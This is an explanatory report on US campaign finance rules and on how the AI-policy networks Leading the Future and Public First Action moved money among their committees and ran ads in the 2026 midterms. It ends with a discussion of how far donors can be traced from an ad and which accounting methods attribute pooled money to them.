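# Transfers between AI policy committees and the DNC's 2028 rule on denouncing outside ads

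## What are super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups, and what may they do with their money?

In the 2026 US midterm elections, two rival sets of political committees focused on AI regulation moved tens of millions of dollars among themselves before spending it on advertising. On 23 November 2026, the Democratic National Committee (DNC) announced that candidates must sign a pledge to denounce certain outside ads if they want to take part in its 2028 presidential primary debates. The rule depends on who runs an ad, but after one or two transfers, that organisation may not be the one the original donors gave to.

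Leading the Future, a super PAC, opposes regulation that it believes would constrain AI innovation. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group, calls for safety regulation and guardrails. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), published by the investigative outlet Bellingcat, describes both. Each heads a network of legally separate committees and nonprofits that share funders or direction. Each group's legal status largely determines what it may do with its money and how much it must disclose about where the money came from.

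### The kinds of committee

American campaign finance law is easier to follow if one starts from where the money ends up. Money that may reach a candidate's own account is subject to low caps. Money that an outside group spends on its own ads is subject to none. The dollar limits below are those for 2025–2026 in the FEC's *Contribution limits to nonconnected PACs*. (The FEC is the Federal Election Commission, which collects and publishes federal campaign finance reports.)

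| Kind | Who may give | Most an individual may give | Does it name its donors? | May it give to candidates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate committee | Individuals, PACs, party committees, other candidates' committees | $3,500 per election | Yes, all but the smallest | Yes, $2,000 per election to another candidate |
| Traditional PAC | Individuals, other PACs, party and candidate committees | $5,000 a year | Yes, all but the smallest | Yes, $3,500 or $5,000 per election, depending on its status |
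| Super PAC | Individuals, companies, unions, other political committees | No limit | Yes, all but the smallest | No |
| Hybrid PAC | As for a traditional PAC (first account) or a super PAC (second account) | $5,000 a year (first account); no limit (second) | Yes, all but the smallest | From the first account only |
| 501(c)(4) group | Individuals, companies, unions, other groups | No limit | Generally no | No, if it is a corporation |

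A candidate committee is the campaign's own committee, which pays the staff and buys the candidate's ads. To raise $1 million from individuals for a single election, it would need at least 286 donors giving the maximum. Companies and unions may not give to it from their own funds.

Traditional PACs (political action committees) collect money from many people and give it to candidates. Some are set up by a company, union or trade association and may ask only people connected with that sponsor for money. Others have no sponsor and may ask anybody, according to the FEC's *Political Action Committees (PACs)*. The FEC counts a gift to such a PAC against the donor's limit for a candidate if the donor keeps control of the money or knows that a substantial portion of it will go to that candidate.

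A super PAC makes only independent expenditures, which expressly call for a candidate's election or defeat and are not coordinated with a campaign. Because it gives nothing to candidates or parties, it may accept contributions of any size. It may not take money from foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks or federally chartered corporations, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. The Campaign Legal Center's *PACs, Super PACs and More* explains that traditional PACs may also spend unlimited amounts on independent ads, so a super PAC's advantage is in the contributions it may accept. Both kinds of PAC must register with the FEC and file public reports.

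A hybrid PAC keeps two separate bank accounts. Contributions to the first are subject to the ordinary limits, and the PAC may use that money to give to candidates. It may accept unlimited contributions to the second, which it uses for independent expenditures, other ads that refer to a federal candidate, and general voter drives.

A 501(c)(4) group is a different sort of thing, because it need not be a political committee at all. It is a nonprofit "social welfare" organisation, with a name that comes from a section of the tax code, and it may do some election work so long as that is not its primary activity. It generally does not have to name its donors in public. ("Generally", because a group that spends more than $10,000 a year on certain broadcast ads close to an election must report the names of some contributors.)

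The Campaign Legal Center, which lobbies and litigates for tighter campaign finance law, applies the phrase "dark money" in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) to groups that spend on elections without disclosing where the money came from. Super PACs must report their donors, but their spending becomes dark money when one of those donors is a nonprofit that keeps its own donors private. The super PAC's report then lists the nonprofit but not the original donor, the person or company whose own money started the chain of transfers.

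### The two rulings of 2010

The freedom to raise and spend unlimited money rests on rulings from the first three months of 2010. Citizens United, a 501(c)(4) group, had made a film about Hillary Clinton and wanted to offer it on cable video-on-demand within 30 days of the 2008 presidential primaries. Federal law then barred companies and unions from using their own funds for broadcasts that named a candidate so close to a vote, or for any message that expressly urged a candidate's election or defeat.

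On 21 January 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the ban on corporate spending in *Citizens United v. FEC*. According to the FEC's summary, the Court relied on its earlier decision in *Buckley v. Valeo*, which allowed limits on gifts to candidates because a gift can be made in exchange for a favour, but rejected limits on overall spending, where the Court saw less danger of corruption. The majority applied this reasoning to companies and held that independent expenditures "do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption". The Court left in place the ban on companies giving to candidates and upheld the rules that make advertisers identify themselves and file reports. Some donors still avoid disclosure, and the Campaign Legal Center's *Defending Federal Limits on Corporate Spending in Elections (Citizens United v. FEC)* blames the decision for the heavy use of nonprofit corporations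 by wealthy people who want to influence elections secretly.

*Citizens United* lifted limits on independent spending but did not settle how much a donor could give to a group that spends independently. SpeechNow.org was an association of people who wanted to pool their money for independent ads, and federal law capped each person's gift to it at $5,000. A district court refused to suspend the cap. It thought that nominally independent groups were well placed to serve as "conduits for corruption", and it worried that wealthy donors would hide behind "dubious and misleading names". On 26 March 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington disagreed, reasoning that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can a gift to a group that does nothing else, so the government has no ground for limiting the gift. According to the FEC, the court upheld the requirement to register and report because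 it helps the public find out who is behind a message about a candidate and whose money paid for it. Super PACs arose from this ruling, and they may accept gifts of any size but must publicly disclose their donors.

*SpeechNow* is the less secure of the two rulings. The Bangor Daily News (2025) reported that other lower courts followed it but the Supreme Court never reviewed it. In 2024 Maine's voters approved a cap on donations to super PACs, and the next year a federal judge struck it down on much the same reasoning as in *SpeechNow*. The federal appeals court in Boston heard the case in late July 2026, as Miller reported in *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs* (2026). CREW, a watchdog group that supports the cap, told the court that gifts to super PACs can corrupt and sometimes have. Its example is Bob Menendez, the former senator, whom prosecutors accused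 of taking bribes in the form of donations to a super PAC that was not coordinating with him. That prosecution ended without a conviction, which weakens the example, but it still shows how a politician might value a gift to a legally independent group. The judges then asked for further briefs, and CREW filed one on 11 September. A win for Maine would not by itself overturn *SpeechNow*, but it would mean that two appeals courts disagree about whether donations to super PACs may be capped.

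For now, the law gives a candidate no say over independent spending. A super PAC's ad is the super PAC's own speech, and the candidate it praises has no more power to take it off the air than the candidate it attacks. A party is in much the same position, since Congress may not cap this spending and the DNC certainly can't. The DNC does control its own debate stage, so its pledge applies to candidates, who can lose their place in a debate while the groups behind the ads keep spending, as Schneid points out in *To Debate in 2028, Democrats Will Have to Disavow Dark Money* (2026). Rahmanan (2026), in *Progressives have seized the DNC's rulebook*, adds that candidates remain free to benefit from the money they condemn. The party's chairman, Ken Martin, himself calls the pledge an "imperfect step forward", as quoted by Quarshie (2026) in *DNC's 2028 dark money crackdown has a problem*.

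### Transfers and independent expenditures

Suppose a donor gives $1 million to super PAC A. A gives the money to super PAC B, which spends all of it on a television ad asking people to vote for a candidate for Congress.

Money has changed hands three times, but only B's purchase of the ad is an independent expenditure. A's payment to B is a transfer, which is money that one committee or group gives to another. B is the paying organisation, which means that it buys the ad and its name goes on it.

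A and B each report paying out $1 million, so anyone who adds the two figures gets $2 million, even though voters saw only $1 million worth of advertising. B's report lists A as the source of the money, so a reader who wants to find the original donor has to check A's report as well. If A were a 501(c)(4) group, there would generally be no public list of donors to check.

*SpeechNow* concerned gifts from individuals, but the FEC later confirmed in advisory opinions that a super PAC may also take unlimited sums from companies, unions and political committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns*. Another super PAC is a political committee. The FEC's *Limits on contributions made by nonconnected PACs* says that super PACs "cannot make contributions", but in a passage about gifts to candidates. Elsewhere, the FEC's guidance says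 that any nonconnected committee (one without a corporate or union sponsor) may give unlimited amounts to super PACs. The natural reading is that a super PAC's money may not go to candidates, parties or the PACs that fund them, but may go to other super PACs without limit.

This follows from the logic of the 2010 rulings. The donor could have given the whole $1 million directly to B, so sending it through A evades no limit. The earmarking rules have little effect here for the same reason. A donor earmarks a gift by telling an intermediary where to send it, and the law counts a gift earmarked for a candidate against the donor's limit for that candidate. Gifts to super PACs have no such limit, as CREW argued in its September brief, so the earmarking rule has no limit to protect.

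The one restriction that does apply is that nobody may make a contribution in another person's name, help someone else do so, or knowingly accept such a contribution, as the FEC explains. A transfer that A and B both report under their own names does not break that rule on its face. It is less clear whether a donor who used A purely as a front would break it.

### The ban on coordination

B's ad counts as independent only if B does not coordinate it with the candidate. When a donor coordinates an ad with a candidate or a party, the law treats the ad as a contribution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Political Campaign Contributions and Congress*. For a traditional PAC, the cost of the ad would count towards the few thousand dollars that it may give the candidate. A super PAC may not give candidates anything, so it may not coordinate any advertising with them.

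Ballotpedia's *U.S. Supreme Court strikes down campaign finance restrictions* gives a clear example of coordination, which is consulting a candidate about television ads or mailers. If B's director called the campaign manager, asked which towns needed more advertising and bought airtime to match, the $1 million ad would very likely become an illegal $1 million contribution. B can have exactly the same goals as the campaign, but it can't plan its ads with the campaign. The Campaign Legal Center thinks the current rules are too weak to guarantee real independence, and its study of the AI industry calls for stronger rules and better enforcement.

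On 30 June 2026, in *NRSC v. FEC*, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its own candidates. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court reasoned that limits on gifts to candidates, together with the rules on earmarking and disclosure, already do enough to stop donors from using a party to get round the law. The law firm Covington & Burling notes in its *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) that the ruling changes neither what individuals may give to candidates and parties nor the right of companies to fund outside groups. The rule for super PACs is also unchanged, so they may spend any amount as long as they do not coordinate with the candidate.

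This means a candidate who signs the DNC's pledge can condemn a super PAC's ad in public but cannot agree with the super PAC on a better one.

No comparable rule separates committees A and B. The ban covers dealings with candidates and parties, so two super PACs may share polling, divide races between them and decide together which one puts its name on an ad. Leading the Future mostly acts as committee A. According to Koltai, FEC filings show that it passes most of its money to other super PACs in its network, which run the ads. Public First Action also funds super PACs that run ads, but it is a nonprofit.

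## How did money move between the AI policy committees in 2026?

Leading the Future and Public First Action each collected large gifts and passed much of the money to two super PACs, one aimed at Democratic voters and one at Republicans. The super PACs bought the ads.

### Leading the Future

Almost all of Leading the Future's reported money came from four people. The super PAC launched in August 2025, and its first filing, on the FEC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), runs to the end of that year. On 22 August the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, split equally in the filing between its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. On 12 September Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each. A company listed as Perplex AI Inc. gave $100,000. Andreessen Horowitz gave another $25 million in February 2026, bringing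 the total to $75.1 million by the end of March, according to Leading the Future's next FEC filing (2026).

Koltai gives a larger figure, $125 million, for what the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders have put into the network as a whole. Leading the Future had probably not received that much by the autumn. If it had, it would have had about $73 million left after paying out about $52 million, but the whole network's most recent reports showed $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. The rest of the $125 million may be pledges, or gifts to a nonprofit in the network. The group's announcements are just as hard to match to its filings. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported the group's statement in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than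 $140 million, but Leading the Future's FEC filings then showed little more than half of that.

Leading the Future passed equal amounts to Think Big, which addresses Democratic voters, and American Mission, which addresses Republicans. It gave each committee $5 million on 15 December 2025 and another $5 million on 24 February 2026. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that each received a further $10 million between April and June. The total of $20 million each matches Koltai's figures.

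Think Big has since received more. *Think Big* (2026), a page on the publication Transformer's tracker, shows $24.5 million from Leading the Future by 14 October. The tracker collects the latest FEC filings every six hours, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*.

If $40 million of the $52 million went to the two party-facing committees, what did the other $12 million buy? The filings up to March account for about $4.4 million of it:

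- $3 million went to American Mission Florida on 4 March. Leading the Future labelled this a "non-federal committee", which means that it works on state elections.
- $500,000 went to Build American AI, the network's own 501(c)(4) group, in October 2025.
- About $890,000 went on running the organisation. Three-quarters of that went to one firm, Prusik Partners of Henderson, Nevada, mostly for consulting and legal fees. Leading the Future also spent $89,000 on polling, and smaller sums on compliance, lawyers and insurance.

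The $12 million probably also includes the extra $4.5 million for Think Big, since Koltai's total seems to be more recent than the breakdown. If so, about $3 million of Leading the Future's spending since April remains unexplained.

### Public First Action

Public First launched some months after Leading the Future to counter it, according to Sledge's Intercept investigation, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Its nonprofit, Public First Action, announced at the end of June that it had raised $80 million. The AI company Anthropic had given it $20 million by then, a person familiar with the matter told Axios (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). If both figures are right, some $60 million came from other donors, whom the group generally need not name. Anthropic's total has since reached $40 million, according to Koltai, though Sledge reports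 that the company has barred its money from being spent on elections.

Public First Action funds three super PACs. It gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and $7.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans. Former Democratic congressman Brad Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, and former Republican congressman Chris Stewart leads Defending Our Values PAC, according to *Public First*, a page in the campaign finance tracker of the newsletter Citation Needed.

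The third super PAC, Public First PAC, received $1 million from the nonprofit. Unlike the other two, it has bought no ads of its own. Transformer's *Public First* (2026) shows that most of its money came from individuals, whose names are public. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported in July that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. Other Anthropic employees gave more than $2 million in total, and one OpenAI employee gave $5,000. Public First PAC passed nearly all of its money to the two party-facing committees. Between April and June, it raised about $3.4 million and sent $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy.

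### What the transfers add up to

The table sets Koltai's figures, published on 2 November, beside the latest ones in FEC filings, Axios' reports and Transformer's tracker.

| Payer | Recipient | Recipient's audience | Koltai's figure | Latest figure (date it runs to) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Think Big | Democratic voters | $20.0M | $24.5M (14 October) |
| Leading the Future | American Mission | Republican voters | $20.0M | $20.0M (30 June) |
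| Public First Action | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Democratic voters | $15.4M | $15.4M (30 September) |
| Public First Action | Defending Our Values PAC | Republican voters | $7.9M | $7.94M (30 September) |
| Public First Action | Public First PAC | None directly, as it buys no ads | $1.0M | $1.0M (30 September) |
| Public First PAC | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Democratic voters | $4.0M | $4.05M (30 September) |
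| Public First PAC | Defending Our Values PAC | Republican voters | $0.3M | $0.3M (30 September) |
| **Total** | | | **$68.6M** | **$73.2M** |

Even the higher total leaves out the end of the campaign. Committees must report large independent expenditures within a day or two, but they report gifts and transfers only at intervals. The post-election reports were due in early December and cover 15 October to 23 November. One example is the FEC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) from MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. Transformer's pages from the first two days of December did not yet include post-election reports from the AI committees. Any transfers during that reporting period would raise the total.

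The table also counts some money twice. It includes the $1 million that Public First Action gave to Public First PAC, and it includes at least part of that money again when the PAC passed it on. The PAC raised about $3.91 million from other donors and passed on $4.35 million, so between $440,000 and $1 million of what it passed on must have come from the nonprofit. Counting that money once lowers the latest total to between $72.2 million and $72.8 million. The same correction lowers Koltai's $68.6 million by up to $1 million.

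Adding up what each committee received overstates the total because it counts transfers between them twice. By the end of March, Leading the Future had received $75.5 million including interest, Think Big at least $10.5 million and American Mission at least $10.25 million, for a sum of more than $96 million. But $20 million of that is money Leading the Future transferred to the other two, so only about $76 million was new. Citation Needed's *Networks* gives $75.8 million for the three committees combined, so it evidently excludes the transfers.

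Totals for the other side also count some money twice. Public First's three super PACs reported $34.1 million in receipts by the end of September, but $4.35 million of that was money one of them had given to the other two. Adding Public First Action's own fundraising would count another $24.3 million twice.

### Which came first, the transfers or the ads?

The super PAC Leading the Future had reported no independent expenditures of its own by early June 2026, according to Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026). Until then, its money paid for such spending only after the super PAC transferred it to other committees. The first instalment, $5 million to American Mission, was still unspent at the end of 2025. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported that American Mission ended the year with $5.25 million, exactly the sum of that instalment and $250,000 from a company called Lonsdale Enterprises.

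The networks began advertising before they had finished moving money. Think Big was already paying for ads against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York, by 16 March, and American Mission was paying for ads supporting Clay Fuller in Georgia by 20 March, as Transformer's *All Activity* shows. Both committees received their largest transfers after those dates.

Defending Our Values started 2026 with less than $24,000. By 3 June it had received $5.3 million and spent $4.9 million, according to its filing with the FEC (2026), and it received about $3 million more over the summer. Public First PAC sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy on 12 June, the month of Bores's primary. The head organisations seem to have topped up the committees as they ran low, which let them see how a race was going before deciding how much more to send.

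The funding of Building the Future, a late addition to Leading the Future's network, is harder to trace. It began advertising in mid-October, according to Citation Needed, and spent $2.51 million supporting one Republican, Darline Graham. Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026) shows no receipts up to 30 September, so the money for those ads came in too late for that quarter's report.

Some of the transferred money was not spent on ads. Think Big had spent $23.1 million by 14 October but had made only $18.8 million of independent expenditures even by 1 December, so at least $4.3 million went to something else. Jobs and Democracy likewise spent at least $1.6 million on other things. It can also be hard to tell who received the money spent on ads. The Campaign Legal Center (2026) alleged in an FEC complaint that Think Big and American Mission concealed who they were really paying, and The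 Intercept reported that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies.

### The Bores race

Alex Bores is a member of the New York State Assembly who wrote a bill to regulate AI. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, and the race became the main battle between the two networks. Sledge calculates that together they spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, of which $21.3 million, or 42%, was spent supporting or opposing Bores.

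Transformer's figures total $23.2 million, $1.9 million more than Sledge's. The difference may come from later filings. Think Big spent $8.16 million against Bores. Jobs and Democracy spent $15.03 million for him, which was 81% of its independent expenditures by 1 December, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026).

Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June, although the network that supported him outspent the network that opposed him by nearly two to one. The spending totals don't show whether the money made a difference or whether Think Big's attacks worked. Lasher had his own campaign and supporters, and nobody knows how Bores would have done if neither network had spent money on the race. In an interview with The Intercept, Bores credited the spending with raising the profile of AI as a political issue.

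In other races, the networks' candidates have mostly won. An article reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office counted 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future, of whom 25 had won their primaries, two had not yet faced voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only with Bores. But a group can easily build a good record by backing likely winners, and Think Big's list includes Ritchie Torres, Jimmy Panetta and several other sitting members of Congress.

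Spending fell sharply after the primaries. Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future's network had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, mostly in safe seats, despite having $34 million in hand. Sledge allowed for a last-minute increase, but if there was one, it was not large. By 1 December Jobs and Democracy had spent $18.5 million on independent expenditures, and Defending Our Values had spent $7.9 million, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Citation Needed puts Leading the Future's network at $37.6 million, in a count that includes ads from mid-October onwards. These figures add up to about $64 million, roughly $13 million more than the networks had spent on the primaries.

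Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, said that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". This is plausible, but a more ordinary explanation also fits the numbers. Fewer people vote in a primary, so the same money reaches a larger share of them, and in a safe seat the primary usually decides who goes to Congress. A network that wants allies in both parties also has little reason to care which party wins a close race in November.

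### What the ads said

Many of the ads avoided the subject of AI, as one would expect if it had become a liability. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns for or against midterm candidates, with examples from Google's public archive of political ads. The article matches the committee that paid for an ad with FEC filings showing who funded that committee.

Leading the Future was the main funder of two committees that ran ads with opposite partisan messages. In Utah, Think Big ran an ad saying that Ben McAdams, a Democrat, had "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, American Mission ran an ad calling Chris Gober, a Republican, a "MAGA warrior". The other network also supported candidates from both parties in Texas, where Defending Our Values backed the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and Jobs and Democracy backed the Democrat Colin Allred. Across that network, ads praised or criticised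 Trump depending on the audience.

None of those four ads mentions AI, and Koltai found that the networks' ads often leave it out. Viewers could not have worked out from these ads what the funders wanted. A Democrat in Utah who liked the message about MAGA had no reason to suspect that the same money was also paying for praise of a MAGA warrior in Texas. The finding doesn't show how much of the money bought ads that didn't mention AI, because "often" is not a percentage and the study covers online video but not broadcast television or leaflets.

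The ads contradict each other about Trump, which raises the question of whether the networks are being dishonest. They are not trying to influence policy on Trump. Each network wants members of Congress from both parties who share its view of AI regulation, and pays for whatever message it thinks will get them elected, as an ordinary interest group might. But outside advertising is usually defended on the grounds that it tells voters something about their choice, and these ads left out the one issue on which their funders had a position.

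### Why have a committee for each party?

The networks describe their aims as bipartisan. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Axios that the group was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions", and Public First Action presents itself as a bipartisan advocate for AI safety. This explains why each network supports candidates in both parties, but not why either needs a separate committee for each party, since a single super PAC may lawfully buy ads for both.

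One practical reason, judging by the filings, may be that some donors want to help only one party's candidates. The investor Ronald Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, and Lonsdale Enterprises gave its $250,000 to American Mission, where neither gift would pay for the other party's ads. This can't be the whole explanation, because some donors gave to committees for both parties. Jan Leike of Anthropic, for example, gave $100,000 to Jobs and Democracy and the same amount to Defending Our Values.

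Another likely reason is that an ad has to identify the organisation paying for it. A Democratic candidate would probably rather have the support of a committee that backs only Democrats than of one that also pays for ads about MAGA warriors. Carson and Stewart, both former members of Congress, give each of Public First's committees a familiar figure from the party it supports. This is an inference from how the networks are set up, and neither network has given it as a reason.

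Citation Needed criticises the split, arguing that it lets Leading the Future's network support friendly candidates in both parties while opposing those who favour stronger oversight, and that passing money through several layers "obscures the original source of the funds". The first claim is right, and the network is unlikely to deny it. The second is weaker when the layers are all super PACs, because the donors can still be traced with some extra work. A reader who sees Think Big's name on an ad can find Leading the Future in its filings, and then the Brockmans and Andreessen Horowitz in Leading the Future's.

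The charge has more force where a nonprofit is involved, and here the side that wants more regulation looks worse. Leading the Future gave money to its nonprofit, whereas Public First Action, on the pro-regulation side, is a nonprofit that gives money to super PACs. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* compared the networks and found that it was the only AI nonprofit doing so at the time. The Campaign Legal Center treats the networks alike, counting more than $180 million from OpenAI, Anthropic and a few of the industry's leading figures as one effort to buy influence over AI policy, even though much of the money went to groups that opposed each other.

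Both critics trace the design to Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. According to The Intercept (2026), Fairshake's network also had separate Republican and Democratic affiliates, and its funders were Andreessen Horowitz and the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple Labs. Leading the Future therefore shares a major funder with Fairshake, and Citation Needed reports that they also share a strategist. Sledge says that Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024, while the article reposted by Lieu's office gives a figure of $200 million.

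Sledge says its method was to build up a huge reserve, punish candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules, and give generously to allies in both parties. The threat matters as much as the spending, because a politician who has seen a colleague lose may try to avoid becoming the next target. Leading the Future's network has followed this method closely. Think Big has supported more than a dozen Democrats, and Bores is the only candidate it has paid to attack.

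## How far can an ad be traced back to its donors?

On 9 June 2026, two weeks before the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, Jobs and Democracy PAC began a new round of television and online ads supporting Alex Bores. To find out whose money paid for them, a voter would have had to work backwards through four records, the last of which did not exist until three weeks after the vote.

### One ad, followed backwards

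The label on an outside group's ad must give the group's full name and an address, phone number or website, and must state that no candidate authorised the ad. On television, a representative must also say that the group is responsible for the content. Federal law does not require the label to name donors, so viewers learned only that Jobs and Democracy PAC had paid.

The next record is the spending report, which an outside group must file with the FEC within 48 hours of an ad's first appearance if it spends $10,000 or more on a race. In the last 20 days before a vote, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on 10 June, lists $212,520 for television time, $209,269 for online advertising and $36,000 for production, all paid to Bryson Gillette, a communications firm in Santa Barbara, California.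 The form also names the candidate, and the treasurer declares on it, under penalty of perjury, that the committee did not coordinate the ads with a campaign or party.

The form has no space for donors. It doesn't identify the ad either, so someone who saw a particular commercial can match it to the report only by its date and by whether it ran on television or online.

Before the vote, these quick reports were the only official record of most of the committee's spending on the race. The 10 June form gives a running total of $3.94 million. The committee eventually spent $15.03 million for Bores, so about $11 million came later. Some of the quick reports may have been late, as an FEC analyst raised concerns in July about the timing of the committee's 48-hour reports from the spring. The committee did not dispute them, and Jobs and Democracy PAC's *Response to Request for Additional Information*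 (2026) describes new procedures for getting information from its staff and vendors promptly.

Donors' names appear only in a committee's periodic reports. In an election year, some committees file quarterly reports in April, July, October and the following January, with extra reports before and after elections in which they are active. Others file every month. Jobs and Democracy's last donor report before the primary was due on 11 June and covered 1 April to 3 June. Anything the committee received after 3 June and before the primary was not public until the next report, due on 15 July.

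The voter would have learned from that pre-primary report that Public First PAC was one of the committee's funders. Public First PAC's own reports are the fourth record. The dates of the gifts and transfers below come from the quarterly report it filed with the FEC late on 15 July.

| Date in 2026 | Event | When the public could see it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May | Dario Amodei gives Public First PAC $1 million | 15 July |
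| 22 May to 3 June | Public First PAC sends Jobs and Democracy $1.3 million in three transfers | About 11 June |
| 8 to 11 June | Five more people give Public First PAC $2.4 million | 15 July |
| 9 June | The new ads for Bores begin | 10 June, without donors |
| 12 June | Public First PAC sends Jobs and Democracy $2 million | 15 July |
| 23 June | Bores loses the primary | 23 June |

Public First PAC's report covers April through June, so the committee published nothing about its donors between mid-April and mid-July. A voter who checked its latest report in the week of the primary would have found two large donors, the nonprofit Public First Action and Michael Cohen of the University of California, who gave $500,000.

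Those were the wrong names for most of the $1.3 million. Public First PAC began April with $445,842, and Amodei's gift was practically the only money it received before 8 June, so at least $854,000 must have been his. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* reported the gift when the filing came out, 22 days after the vote.

The delay was longer in North Carolina. Jobs and Democracy spent $1.62 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, whose primary was on 3 March. In mid-April, six weeks later, FEC filings still showed only one gift to any of the network's three super PACs, $50,000 from the nonprofit to Defending Our Values, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. The filings listed no donors to Jobs and Democracy, which had paid for the ads supporting Foushee.

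How much this matters depends on what voters want to know. News coverage had already linked these committees to the campaign for AI regulation, so a New Yorker could have learned what the money was for without learning Amodei's name. But a voter who cared whether the head of an AI company was paying could not have found out from the filings in time.

### Where each chain ends

Leading the Future's main chain consists only of super PACs, and its main donors' names were public weeks before the ads ran. Think Big was running ads against Bores by mid-March. Its filing for the end of 2025 already listed Leading the Future as a donor, and Leading the Future's filing for the same period, due on 31 January, listed Andreessen Horowitz's founders and the Brockmans.

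The filings are still easy to misread. In a complaint to the FEC in May, the Campaign Legal Center said Leading the Future had received $25 million from Marc Andreessen, $25 million from Ben Horowitz and $50 million from their firm. With the Brockmans' $25 million and a small gift from the AI company Perplexity, that comes to $125.1 million. But Leading the Future's filings show only $75.1 million in gifts by the end of March, and the first filing splits the firm's gift between its two founders. The Campaign Legal Center seems to have counted the same $50 million twice, once under the firm and once under its founders.

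The same double count may explain why Koltai cites FEC filings for a total of $125 million. Double counting fits the numbers better than pledges or gifts to a nonprofit would, although Transformer reported in April that Leading the Future itself claimed to have raised $125 million.

Tracing also stops at Build American AI, the 501(c)(4) group in Leading the Future's network. The super PAC's reports show money going to the nonprofit but not what the nonprofit bought with it. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Wired report that the group was paying lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry. Someone who sees one of those posts has no FEC spending report to look up, and any other donors to the group are undisclosed.

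On the other side, the filings don't identify the donors at the start of the chain, where most of the money enters. A Jobs and Democracy ad can soon be traced back to Public First Action, a nonprofit. The FEC's *Public First Action Inc*, a profile page, lists it as a filer of reports on "electioneering communications", which are broadcast ads that name a federal candidate shortly before an election, but shows no contributors. A nonprofit corporation has to name only the donors who gave for the purpose of running such ads, so gifts towards its general work stay private.

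A donor can still disclose its gifts voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it announced its first $20 million on 12 February and its second on 21 July. Without those announcements, the public would have had no official record of either gift.

Other nonprofits reveal far less. Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on a group of Democratic super PACs that spent heavily at the end of the midterms. At least $26 million of their money came from a nonprofit that was only weeks old. In *FEC should investigate Alaska nonprofit and super PAC’s apparent straw donor scheme*, the watchdog CREW accuses another new nonprofit of acting as a front for people who wanted to influence Alaska's Senate race. Public First Action gives less ground for that accusation, since it has well-known leaders, announces its fundraising totals and runs campaigns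 under its own name. That makes it more credible, but it doesn't reveal who supplied the rest of its money.

### Why pooled money has no single source

Suppose Ann gives a committee $1 million on Monday and Ben gives it $1 million on Tuesday. On Wednesday the committee spends $1 million on an ad. We can't tell from the bank records whose money bought the ad, because both gifts went into one balance. We need a convention for attributing the spending to donors, and there are several.

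First-in-first-out tracing treats the oldest money as spent first, so Ann bought the ad. Proportional tracing treats every dollar that leaves as a sample of what was in the account, so Ann and Ben bought half each. Last-payer tracing is cruder because it covers only those who paid directly into the account of the committee that bought the ad. If Ann and Ben had both given through another committee, it would identify that committee rather than Ann or Ben. Courts have used both first-in-first-out and proportional tracing for a similar problem, when a trustee mixes several people's money in one account.

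The choice of tracing method can change which donors the money is traced to. Andreessen Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million in August 2025, and the Brockmans gave $25 million in September. In December, the super PAC sent $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission. First-in-first-out tracing would attribute all $10 million to Andreessen Horowitz, while proportional tracing would attribute about half to the Brockmans.

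By the end of March, Leading the Future had paid out about $24.4 million, which is less than its first gift. First-in-first-out tracing treats the earliest gifts as spent first, so under that method none of the Brockmans' money had been spent yet. Every large donor's name is public, but whether Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped to fund Think Big's first ads against Bores depends on which accounting convention is used.

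#### Jobs and Democracy's money

Jobs and Democracy shows how the methods work over two steps. According to Koltai, it received $15.4 million directly from the nonprofit Public First Action and $4 million from Public First PAC, which had received $1 million from the nonprofit. If Jobs and Democracy had no other income, its total was $19.4 million. The nonprofit's share is 79% if we count only the direct gifts, and 85% if we assume that the PAC passed on all of the nonprofit's $1 million.

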